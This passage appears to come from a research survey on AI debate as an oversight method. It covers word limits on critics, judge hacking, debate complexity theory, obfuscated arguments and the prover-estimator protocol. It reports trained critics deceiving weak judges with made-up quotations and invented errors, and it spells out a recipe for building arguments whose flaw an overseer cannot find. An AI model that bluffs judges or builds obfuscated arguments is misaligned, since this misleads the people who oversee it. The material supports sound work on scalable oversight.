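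The DeepMind team keeps only the proposer's first answer after training, so it can tolerate some bad behaviour from the critic. The team accepts even a lying critic if the critic forces the proposer to write better solutions.

### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a judge that could not solve the problems alone would gain more from a longer debate. In some of the runs with the judge's reasoning turned off and its response cut short, they gave the proposer a rebuttal, with the same kind of word limit as the critique. The coefficient held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither, and accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, training against the weakened judge came close to the accuracy achieved with the standard judge and a critique alone. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal did not help the standard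 judge, probably because its verdicts were already holding up.

The transcripts are less encouraging, because critics facing the weakened judge mostly bluffed. They made up quotations from the solution or claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily convinced. In their rebuttals, proposers wrote in capitals and accused the critic. In one example, the critic told the judge to look closely at a derivative but didn't say what was wrong with it. The proposer answered that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge rightly sided with the proposer.

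In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers and the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The proposer soon learned to ignore its instruction because it could win more easily by solving the problem. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept accepting them. The proposer still reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate with the weakened judge. So the judge can make many more mistakes without greatly reducing the proposer's accuracy, at least over runs of this length.

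Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found that rebuttals do not always help. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), it imitated a small amount of training by sampling many solutions and favouring those that a weak judge scored highest. Adding a rebuttal after the critique made the chosen solutions more accurate on programming problems and visual puzzles, but less accurate on proofs in the formal language Lean. To test whether the debates helped only because they contained more text, the group gave a lone proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate had used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs.

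### How well the runs test the limit

The evidence that a critic helped is much stronger than the evidence that it needed a word limit. The runs without a limit were preliminary. Kenton and colleagues describe them in a few sentences, without accuracy curves, and add in their post that accuracy collapsed. A likely reason is that the critic was winning almost every game, so the proposer had little to gain by being right. But it is unclear how long the critiques became, or whether a limit of 300 or 500 words would also have prevented the collapse.

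The word-limited runs give little evidence about which limit is best. The researchers ran each of the three limits once. These runs behaved alike, so the researchers pooled them for the main results, along with a fourth run that used a different critic prompt. The debate runs varied about as much as repeats of the no-critic run with different random seeds. Since the critic's benefit was only about two percentage points, one run per limit could easily miss a difference that mattered. One can conclude only that limits of up to 150 words were enough to keep this critic from overwhelming this judge.

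Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the designer restricts the players. But they concede that a word limit can keep the critic from explaining a subtle error in enough depth. The judge may then miss the error, in which case the proposer's training will not correct it. How often this happened is unknown, because the results do not separate errors that take one sentence to explain from those that take a page.

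Another difficulty is that the verdict depended on the final answer, not the reasoning. A critic can show in a few words that a step is wrong, but a solution with a bad step may still reach the right answer. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself, and a short critique helps little with that.

### Alternatives to a cap

Making the judge more capable may not be enough to stop it falling for long critiques. Elasky and colleagues found that whether a judge verified the arguments was a better predictor of where debate would work than the judge's capability. In Soumik's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured length more than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it.

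Carro and colleagues propose using several judges. A trick might then have to fool more than one of them, but researchers have hardly tested this in debate. If the judges all like long answers or bold type, a majority vote will not help. Soumik cites a 2025 experiment in which adding perspectives amplified some biases.

Developers could also train the judge to ignore length. The training data could be modelled on Soumik's pairs, with padded answers labelled as ties so that the judge doesn't learn to reward padding, and truncated answers labelled as worse so that it doesn't simply learn to prefer brevity. Soumik cites work from 2024 in which removing bias from the training data made judges less biased. Changing the prompt takes less work, but none of the strategies in Soumik's comparison reduced verbosity bias across all the models. The DeepMind study kept its judge frozen, so it can't show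 whether a retrained judge would have made the word limit unnecessary.

A developer can also leave the judge unchanged and correct its verdicts for length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes such a correction for ranking chatbots, which statistically estimates how much length contributes to a judge's preferences and then removes that contribution. In debate training, the developer would have to keep updating the estimate, since the critic's writing changes as it learns. The critic could also learn to sway the judge in another way, such as by using bold type.

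A penalty for spurious criticism would directly discourage bluffing. Suppose a bluff against a correct solution wins one extra vote, worth 0.125, and the critic loses 0.5 whenever the judge recognises the bluff. Bluffing then lowers the critic's average score once the judge recognises more than one bluff in four. But the same judge that falls for bluffs would have to detect them. If it mistakes real but difficult objections for bluffs, the penalty will train the critic not to report the flaws that are hardest to see.

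Kenton and colleagues trained critics using the true answers, though they did not try such a penalty. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the reward depended on its own classification, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. Rewarding honesty may therefore not be enough if the judge does not respond to honest arguments. In any case, a developer who had the true answers could train the proposer on them directly.

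A simpler idea is to leave the critic untrained, so that it never learns to exploit the judge. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, a critic that merely followed its prompt helped about as much as one whose critiques the group had selected for winning. But when Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind trained a proposer against frozen critics, the results were no better than with no critic. Both findings are tentative, because Arcadia used a small number of questions and the DeepMind runs were preliminary. The DeepMind result is more relevant to long training runs, which give the proposer far more opportunity to learn what a fixed critic misses.

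## How much of an argument a limited debate can cover

A critic with 150 words can refute a solution that has one bad step, but many technical claims need far more than 150 words of support. A debate can still settle such a claim if the debaters argue only about the part they disagree on. Suppose Alice makes a claim that rests on ten others, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for four levels, and that a claim is true exactly when all ten claims directly under it are true. This argument tree has 10,000 claims at the bottom, called leaves, which the judge can check directly. Checking them all at a minute each would take almost seven days without a break.

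In the debate, Alice lists her ten main supporting claims. If her original claim is false, at least one of the ten is false too, and Bob names a false one. Alice then lists the ten claims under that one, Bob again names a false one, and they do this twice more. Bob's fourth choice is a leaf, which the judge checks in a minute. If Alice's original claim is true, so is every leaf, and Bob loses whichever claims he picks. Alice has stated 40 of the 11,110 supporting claims in the tree. At 15 words per claim, that is 600 words instead of about 167,000.

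### Finding the false branch

This works only if Bob can tell at every level which claim is false. Irving and colleagues assumed he could, because debaters in their theoretical model have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) that, under that assumption, the honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps.

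Without that power, Bob may know that Alice's claim is false but not where the flaw is. Alice may even have built an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw neither of them can find. If only one leaf is false and Bob picks branches at random, he has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing the right branch at each level and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the false leaf. He would need about 30,000 debates to have a 95% chance of catching Alice, and the judge could check every leaf in a third of that time.

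Bob's chances are better when an argument still holds despite a few errors. Li and colleagues measure an argument's fragility with a number, ρ. In Alice's tree ρ is 10, because one false claim out of ten is enough to make the claim above it fail. In the example of the published papers, where Alice says that two thirds of them support her, ρ is only about 4. If fragility is at most ρ at each of *d* levels, Bob can catch a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. A tree with four levels and 99 supporting claims under each claim has 96 million leaves, but if ρ is at most 4 at every level, Bob's chance is at least 1 in 256. Fewer than 800 debates then give him a 95% chance of success.

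Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If the only way to learn the judge's opinion of a leaf is to ask for it, any set of rules needs on the order of ρᵈ questions to find the flaw reliably. A designer therefore can't make it possible to check a fragile argument with few questions just by changing the format.

### Levels, turns and words

Khan and colleagues gave each debater three turns of up to 150 words. Ten claims of 15 words fill one turn, so Alice would reach only the third level of her tree. Bob could pick one of the 1,000 claims there, but Alice would have no turn left to state the ten leaves under it.

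More rounds would help her much more than longer turns. With three turns of 300 words, she could list 20 claims at a time and deal with a tree of 8,000 leaves. With six turns of 150 words, she could deal with a million leaves and would write no more in total. In general, a debater who needs *w* words per claim and has *r* turns of *W* words can deal with a tree of

(*W*/*w*)ʳ leaves.

Even the original 450 words could cover a larger argument if split into shorter turns. Ten turns of 45 words, with three claims in each, are enough for 59,049 leaves. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the debaters only narrow the dispute. Real debaters also need words for quotations, rebuttals and definitions, and very short turns leave little room for them.

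An argument can be split even when each step depends on the one before. Irving and colleagues split such arguments in half, as in the debate about counting primes. For a calculation with a million steps, Alice states the result at the halfway point, and about 20 splits narrow her disagreement with Bob to a single step. Even a simple average of a million records takes about 20 splits if the debaters halve the data each time.

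Each halfway result also has to fit into a turn. If it doesn't, Alice can only summarise it, and a summary may have several meanings. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem with their limit of 250 characters. In a debate about a floating iceberg with an air bubble in it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but an increase would make the water spill only if it means the ice and the air together. The dishonest debater could pick whichever meaning protected the step under attack, and the honest one had little room to explain the switch.

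Their remedy was to let the honest debater question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the ambiguous statement. The copy doesn't know which step will be attacked, so it can't choose a meaning that avoids the attack. The questioning takes place outside the transcript, so the judge has to read only the answers that the debater chooses to quote.

### What each extra statement adds

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts questions by the resources needed to answer them, to work out what a debate could settle in principle. They assumed that the debaters play perfectly and replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

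Suppose every program has a time limit and a maximum input length, and the judge can recognise a wrong result. Alone, the judge can run a program to check whether it fails on a particular input. After one statement, the judge can confirm that the program fails on some input, because Alice supplies that input. After a statement and a reply, the judge can confirm that a correct program of at most 20 lines exists. Alice writes the program, Bob gives an input on which he says it fails, and the judge runs it on that input. Bob would have found a failing input if one existed, so if the program passes, it is correct.

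Let *H* be the judge's algorithm and *q* the question. Alice and Bob take turns choosing statements *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, with Alice going first. Alice tries to make *H* output 1, which means "yes", and Bob tries to make it output 0. Alice can force a win if there is an *x*₁ such that for every *x*₂ there is an *x*₃, and so on, such that *H* outputs 1. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

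| Statements | When the answer is "yes" | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) = 1 | P | Does this program fail on this input? |
| One | ∃*x*₁: *H*(*q*, *x*₁) = 1 | NP | Does it fail on any input? |
| Two | ∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂: *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂) = 1 | Σ₂P | Is there a correct program of at most 20 lines? |
| A fixed number, *n* | ∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ … *xₙ*: *H*(*q*, *x*₁, …, *xₙ*) = 1 | ΣₙP | Can the first player force a win within *n* moves? |
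| Polynomially many | The same pattern, with more statements for longer questions | PSPACE | Who wins at Go, with a limit on the number of turns? |

The classes with a fixed number of statements make up the polynomial hierarchy. Complexity theorists generally believe that each extra statement enlarges the class, but nobody has proved it. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This includes simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, as long as the process can be described reasonably briefly at each step.

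A computer can work out who wins a debate by trying every possible exchange one at a time, so it needs to store only one transcript at once. As Barnes and colleagues note, a debate therefore can't settle questions that need much more memory than its transcript takes up. Debaters can get around this limit by questioning copies of their opponent, because the copies' answers draw on material outside the transcript. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long.

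All these results apply to debates whose length can grow with the size of the question. A 900-word cap is the same for every question, so the number of possible transcripts is huge but fixed. Formally, such a debate can settle no more questions than the judge could alone, because a polynomial-time algorithm could go through every transcript. That search is impossible in practice, and the theorems don't help a designer decide whether 900 words are enough for a particular claim.

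Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and do not expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) further object that a debater may be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists. They also think an AI system's advantage over people is likely to come at least as much from what it has learned about the world as from computing power. The complexity theorems describe debaters with a great deal of computing power and leave out how they learn.

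### Stating the whole case at the start

Competitive debaters set out their whole case in their opening speeches. Under this format, Alice would have to write all 11,110 supporting claims before Bob replied. With 20 levels of claims instead of four, she would have to write more than 10²⁰, whereas following one branch would take only 200. The format therefore works only for arguments short enough to write out in full.

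Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater who works on AI debate, points out in a discussion under *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) that this restriction shrinks the class of questions from PSPACE to MA. MA contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a proof of polynomial length that a polynomial-time judge can check using random numbers, with a small chance of error. Such a judge could in principle check the whole proof alone, so Bob can still save the judge time but no longer adds to what the judge can decide.

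*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an example in which an AI coder submits a large change to a program and an AI reviewer checks it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes what one library call does, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. The judge only has to look up the version number. If the coder had to state its whole case first, it would need to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

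But the loss may be smaller than the gap between PSPACE and MA suggests. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe as overly optimistic their earlier hope that debaters could show a huge argument to be trustworthy by unpacking small parts of it when challenged. They conclude that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, even when the debate follows a single branch. Barnes expected practical debates, at least at first, to look much like ones where each side writes out its argument in full.

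### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, uses debate query complexity to measure how much the judge reads. The debate is over the value of a yes-or-no function *f* on an input of *n* bits. One debater argues for "yes" and the other for "no", and they take turns writing single bits. The judge then reads bits of the input or the transcript one at a time, choosing each based on the bits already read. The debate query complexity of *f*, written DQC(*f*), is the smallest number of bits the judge can read and still always reach the correct verdict when the debater with the right answer plays perfectly.

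Their main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)}.

O(log *n*) means at most a constant times the logarithm of *n*, and "/poly" means that the judge may use some information prepared in advance for each input length. So if a polynomial-time judge can settle a question with a polynomially long debate, a judge who reads only a logarithmic number of bits can also settle it with a suitable debate, and the reverse is also true.

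To see why, start with an ordinary debate in which the judge would read everything and then calculate a verdict. That calculation can be written as a circuit of *m* gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice does the calculation for the judge by writing down the value of every gate. If she reaches the wrong verdict, the value of at least one gate does not follow from its two inputs, and Bob gives the location of that gate. The judge reads the location, which takes log₂ *m* bits, then the value of the gate and its two inputs. That makes

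log₂ *m* + 3 bits,

or about 23 for a million gates. Since *m* grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, log *m* grows no faster than a constant times log *n*.

For the reverse direction, a judge who reads *ℓ* bits has two possible places to look after each bit, so there are fewer than 2^*ℓ* places where the judge could ever look. If *ℓ* is logarithmic in *n*, that number is polynomial in *n*, and the debaters can leave out the rounds the judge would never read. By the same count, a judge needs at least log₂ *n* bits whenever every bit of the input can matter.

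Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million-bit input requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but 20 is closer to the minimum. The upper bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit, and it is still only 43 queries for a circuit with a trillion gates.

The judge can read less if Alice writes a longer transcript. Suppose a circuit has a million gates in 1,000 layers. The debaters could start at the output and take turns pointing to one of the two inputs of the current gate, until they reach a bit of the original input. The transcript would be about 1,000 bits long, and the judge would read all of it. If Alice instead writes down the value of every gate, the transcript is a million bits long, but the judge reads only 23 of them. Most experiments have capped the length of the transcript, which favours the first method, whereas capping how much the judge reads would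 favour the second.

Much of this may not carry over to real judges, because the debaters have to know the judge's procedure gate by gate, which is impossible with a person and impractical with a large language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with debaters of limited ability.

Human judgments also vary, so the judge may need to examine a step more than once. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the 2024 protocol for this case, with the judge sampling the disputed judgment repeatedly. The number of samples depends on how strongly small changes in such judgments can affect the final answer. Even if a small change can shift the probability of the final answer by at most the same amount, the paper's formula requires roughly 20 million samples for one disputed step. This number comes from a proof, and a practical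 system might need far fewer.

### Reading little and stopping early

In all these theorems, the judge skips most of a finished debate. Bob could read all million gate values that Alice wrote down and challenge any of them. Irving and colleagues similarly describe a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. They note that such a judge can in theory still decide everything in PSPACE, but suspect that people would make more mistakes this way. When a debate stops early, however, the remaining claims are never made, so Bob can't challenge them.

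In a debate over Alice's tree with three turns of 150 words, Bob's last choice is a third-level claim that rests on ten unstated leaves. The judge has to trust either that Alice could support all ten or that Bob could show that one of them is false. If the judge gives Alice the benefit of the doubt, she can win with a false claim by keeping the flaw on the bottom level. The debate then lacks soundness, the guarantee that an honest critic can always defeat a false claim. If the judge gives Bob the benefit of the doubt, he can defeat a true claim by disputing anything on the third level. The debate then lacks completeness, the guarantee that an honest proposer can always win with a true claim.

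A judge who is good at assessing unfinished arguments can still face this problem. Suppose the judge would correctly assess 99% of the tree's 1,000 third-level claims, and so get about ten wrong. If Alice's claim is true and Bob knows the judge well enough, he can steer the debate to one of those ten and win.

Stopping above the leaves is harmless if the judge can check the claim at the stopping point. In the debate about primes below a billion, stopping after 10 splits would leave the judge with a range of almost a million numbers. After 20 splits, the range would contain fewer than 1,000 numbers, and a judge with a computer could count the primes in it immediately.

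Early stopping also changes what can be concluded from a lack of challenges. In the 2024 protocol, as Holland and colleagues describe it, Bob can challenge any step, and if he never does, the last value Alice wrote becomes the verdict. That is reasonable when Bob has seen every step and could have found an error, but Alice should not get the same credit for steps she had no room to state.

The rules that Barnes and colleagues wrote for human debaters reflect this difference. If a debate ended because no objection was still in dispute, they told the judge to assume that there were no other obvious objections the judge would have accepted. They gave no such instruction for debates that ended by reaching the maximum number of rounds. They were fairly sure that the instruction was not quite right even in the first case, because debaters may have tactical reasons for conceding a point.

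Irving and colleagues suggest letting debaters argue that a question can't be settled within the limit. Suppose a debate about who wins a game has room for only 100 moves. Alice can say that the game will take longer, then try to prolong it while Bob tries to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. If he doesn't, she has shown that the limit was too short. The judge should reward her for admitting ignorance only if she successfully defends her claim that the game will take longer, or debaters could avoid every hard question. A judge who has to choose between two answers, as in most experiments so far, can't record that the debate was too short.

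Barnes and Christiano changed the stopping rule instead. At the end of each round, either debater could give up a small part of their score to go one level deeper, and the debate ended when neither was willing to. This avoids stopping at an arbitrary depth while someone still has a strong objection. But a debater who doesn't know where the flaw is has little reason to give up score for another level.

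If stopping early produces wrong verdicts in training, each wrong verdict may lead to many mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct learning problems in which the debaters can make at most *d* mistakes if every verdict is correct. With *k* wrong verdicts, any learner makes mistakes at least in proportion to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees answers, a few of them wrong, its error rate can eventually fall to the rate of wrong answers. In debate it may never fall that far, because the learner sees only verdicts on particular exchanges. Lechner and colleagues built these problems to prove that this can happen, so it is unclear how often it would happen in real training.

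## Long arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

A debate can also fail even when turns remain, because Bob knows that Alice is wrong but can't find the flaw in her argument. Irving and others had raised this possibility earlier, as a case in which playing well would take too much computation. In experiments that began at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues found that people could cause this kind of failure deliberately, in ordinary English.

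### Physics puzzles and a 90% target

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water with or without the bubble. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team avoided questions that a single argument could settle. A question about slinkies also caused trouble, because videos showed what a slinky does but none of the debaters could explain why.

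Barnes and colleagues had planned to show free-text debates, with statements of up to 350 characters, to large numbers of online workers. They planned to compare the workers' accuracy after the debate with their accuracy before reading anything, or after reading one explanation. But the workers rushed, and more careful judges were still unreliable. The team switched to a stricter goal, that judges should be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the transcript. They wanted honesty to have a large and systematic advantage, and they planned to try harder to break any set of rules that seemed to work. Human judges later reached 84% and 88% accuracy on short stories, which would not have met this goal.

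### How the dishonest side won

Besides dodging questions and shifting the meaning of words, dishonest debaters won by controlling how the judge approached the problem. They broke the puzzle down in a misleading way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who only attacked this framing tended to do badly. The team therefore had both debaters present their own case, and had them write at the same time so that neither could frame the problem first.

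Under the rules the team settled on in late 2019, each debater supported an answer with two to four claims and then objected to the other's claims. A debater could accept an objection or challenge it. As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to carry into the next round. They also told the judge that exactly one debater was trying to be honest and helpful.

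Suppose the dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debate narrows to the claim that five of them are no greater than 10, and then to the claim that two lie "between 5 and 10". The dishonest debater counts 5 twice, once in each half of the range up to 10. The honest debater can ask a copy of the opponent whether "between" includes 5. If it doesn't, 7 is the only prime in the upper half. If it does, the two halves overlap and their counts can't simply be added.

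People can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes. In one, a debater surprised by an answer could replay the debate from the point where the opponent had first used the disputed term. In another, a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate answered the question.

Each fix exposed another problem, and Barnes and Christiano list the rules that they added in response.

| Problem | Rule |
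|---|---|
| True claims add up to a misleading case | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| It is unclear whether a loosely worded claim counts as true | Debaters argue over which of two answers is better |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question | Going a level deeper costs part of the score |
| A debater exaggerates how certain a claim is | A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities |
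| Two claims can't both be true, but nobody knows which is false | Each probability takes the debater's earlier claims as given |

The scoring rule matters because counting only wins usually rewards overconfidence. If a claim is 98% likely to be true, a debater who says 99.99% will look better in 98 cases out of 100 than one who says 98%. With a logarithmic score, the overconfident debater gains 0.03 points on the other in each of those 98 cases but loses 7.6 in each of the remaining two, for an average loss of about 0.12.

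The verdicts also depended on who was judging. Paid online judges were often inattentive, so the team accepted only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, since the debates were meant for people who couldn't solve the puzzles themselves.

### Building an argument that hides its flaw

Barnes ran into the remaining problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. As the dishonest debater, she could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong and had an argument about perpetual motion against it, but she couldn't find the faulty step in the Bernoulli argument, even though she had made it herself.

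A long argument whose flaw nobody can locate is called an obfuscated argument. It differs from an ordinary bad argument because an honest critic as capable as the liar can find nothing specific to object to.

There is a simple recipe for making one. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, *F*. She picks a related claim, *A*, that seems about equally likely to be true or false, and argues that

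1. *A* is true, and
2. if *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Together these two claims imply *F*, so one of them must be false. The flaw is in the first claim if *A* is false and in the second if *A* is true. Nobody knows whether *A* is true, so nobody knows which claim to attack. Alice then splits each claim in the same way, using another uncertain claim. Barnes and Christiano show that two levels give four claims, exactly one of which is false, and that the splitting can continue to any depth. Ten levels give 1,024 claims, of which only one is false.

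If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one. The judge would have to check 500 steps for a 50% chance of finding it, and 950 for a 95% chance. Finding no error in ten steps is also very weak evidence that the argument is sound. A judge who initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or to have one false step would raise the probability that it was sound only from 50% to 50.3%.

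A debate that narrows to one step does even worse. If Bob guesses at each of ten levels, he reaches the false step only about once in a thousand debates. His chances improve if Alice has made many errors, but only to a limited extent. Barnes and colleagues describe a dishonest count over a long range of numbers, where choosing half of the range at random discards about half of the remaining errors each time. Even if there are 100 errors at the start, Bob will probably have none left after about seven choices.

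Another of their examples, slightly tightened here, concerns RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Bob says it isn't prime. He runs a standard test that shows the number has factors without finding them, and he gives a proof that the test is reliable. Alice says it is prime, because it has no prime factor up to some number *X* and none between *X* and its square root. One of her two claims is false, but if Bob could reliably tell which, he could use that ability to factor the number. Alice can reply that Bob's proof must also contain a mistake, although she can't say where.

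Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a judge for long. Bob might be able to explain that checking a proof about the test is much easier than factoring the number, so failing to find a mistake in his proof means more than failing to find one in Alice's argument. They were more worried about the physics puzzles, where they saw no such difference. As far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every puzzle they were studying.

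### Why the judge can't just distrust long arguments

Honest arguments about the same puzzles were also long, and a single mistake could undermine them. Two that the researchers mapped out already had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. When the debaters disagreed about an individual claim at the bottom of the tree, the gap was at most about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which is difficult for a layperson reading about buoyancy.

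A dishonest critic can cast doubt on a whole argument without strongly disputing any part of it. If the argument needs all 30 of its claims to be true, and the critic gives each a 96% chance, the chance that they are all true falls to 29%, assuming they are independent.

One reader of the 2020 post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but feared that the honest debater's reasons would be hard to explain. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will turn messy and another won't. For the same reason, an honest debater may not be able to present the reasoning that led to the answer. That reasoning may rest on shortcuts the judge has no grounds to trust, and spelling everything out produces the same sort of long, fragile argument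 a liar would use.

It is uncertain how common the problem is. Barnes and Christiano present worked examples but do not count how often judges were fooled. When asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, they said nobody had done so systematically. They also thought models might be better than people at building such arguments. The examples show that a capable person can be unable to refute a false argument within a reasonable time, but it is less clear whether a judge would usually believe that argument over a good case for the right answer.

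### Too few words, then too many steps

A short format makes things worse for Bob. At 15 words a step, Alice can fit only 30 of her 1,000 steps into 450 words. Since she doesn't know where the flaw is either, there is a 97% chance that she never writes down the false step. Bob's best reply is that the conclusion must be wrong for some independent reason, and that nobody could be expected to find the error in an argument like Alice's. But he has to fit both points and his own case into 450 words too.

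Raising the limit to 15,000 words would leave room for all 1,000 steps, but checking them at a minute each would take a person almost 17 hours. An AI critic could check them quickly and would then find the flaw. But Alice can use the higher limit too. Each level she adds doubles the number of steps without requiring her to understand the argument any better, and 40 levels give about a trillion steps. A higher limit therefore helps mainly with arguments that someone can check in full.

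Barnes and Christiano similarly conclude that an argument may have to be small compared with the computation used to train the debaters, unless it can survive a few errors. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that small or that robust.

### Doubly-efficient debate

One theoretical reply is to stop Alice from choosing the argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, first circulated in 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras start from the observation that verifying a solution is easier than finding one. Their protocol is meant to require little work from both the judge and the honest debater.

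Everyone agrees in advance on a procedure that would answer the question if a person had the patience to follow it. Each step is either mechanical or a small judgment that a person could make. Alice and Bob both carry out the whole procedure, and Bob then disputes one of Alice's written results, as in the earlier debates over a computation. If the procedure has 1,000 steps, Bob does about as much work as Alice, and the judge makes one check. An honest debater can win this way even against an opponent with exponentially more computing power. Extra power would help a liar find a clever argument, but this procedure only lets the debaters carry out the agreed steps. For example, they might agree to use the standard primality test to settle whether RSA-2048 is prime. Alice then can't argue that "there is no prime factor up to *X*", because that claim isn't one of the test's steps.

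The protocol assumes that such a procedure exists and that the debaters have the resources to carry it out in full. When the steps include human judgments that vary from one occasion to the next, small changes in those judgments must not affect the final answer too much. Alice also needs enough room to write down every step.

The assumption about the amount of computation needed is the hardest to meet. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an AI system may reach an answer in a few steps that only another AI could judge, while the version a person could judge is far longer. If the length of the human version were the cube of the AI version's, 1,000 steps would become a billion, and Alice might be unable to write them out. The debaters could use the short version as a guide, break the problem into smaller ones, and follow a single path down to something a person can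 judge. But this again lets Alice choose how to split her claims, so the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed another protocol in 2025 that keeps the splitting but gives Bob a different job. He no longer has to say which of Alice's claims is false. Alice is now called the prover and Bob the estimator, and each round has three steps:

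1. Alice splits her claim into several sub-claims.
2. Bob writes down the probability that each sub-claim is true.
3. Alice picks the sub-claim where she thinks Bob's number is most wrong, and the next round is about that one.

At the bottom, the judge checks a claim directly. Bob does well if his probabilities fit what the judge finds, and Alice does well if she can show they don't.

In the RSA case, Bob can give each of Alice's two claims a probability of 50%, which is far too low to establish that the number is prime. Alice could beat him by picking the true claim and showing that 50% is too low, but she doesn't know which one is true. Not knowing where the flaw is therefore keeps Alice from winning, whereas it made Bob lose in the earlier protocol. Bob also needs only about as much computing power as Alice has.

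The 1,000-step argument is harder to judge. Bob can give every step a probability of 99.9%, which allows for one error on average and, if the steps are independent, implies only a 37% chance that the whole argument holds. Alice can't say where he is wrong. But a dishonest Bob could give the same probabilities for an argument with no errors. An honest Alice would then have to show that the right figure is 100%, and the judge would need to check on the order of 1,000 steps to notice the difference.

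The protocol therefore needs a stability condition: small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims must not greatly change the probability of the claim they support. A long chain in which every step is necessary fails this condition, but an argument from 1,000 independent measurements can meet it. Suppose about 700 of them favour Alice's claim and she needs only 600. Lowering each probability by a tenth of a percentage point reduces the expected number by one, which leaves it well above 600. To defeat her, Bob would have to lower each probability by about ten points, and a couple of hundred checks would expose that.

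A second important condition is that Alice must know how to correctly answer the claims she makes along the way. Irving explains in an online discussion that stability alone would be too easy to satisfy, because a standard algebraic trick can re-encode a problem so that there is always plenty of independent evidence about it. That would make even a fragile argument look stable, but it wouldn't help an Alice who couldn't answer questions about the re-encoded version.

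When these conditions hold, an honest Alice should come out ahead on average, and a dishonest one should come out behind if Bob's probabilities are accurate. However, some true claims can no longer win. If the only known argument for a claim is a long chain, Alice can't defend it against small doubts about every step, however sure she is of each one. When overseeing an AI system, this is usually the better kind of error, because failing to approve a sound plan does less harm than approving a dangerous one. But it excludes a lot of technical reasoning, since mathematical proofs and arguments that a program works on every input are normally chains. Doubly-efficient debate can handle such a chain if it is short enough for the debaters to write out, whereas prover-estimator debate requires a more robust argument for the same conclusion.

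### An attempt to train it

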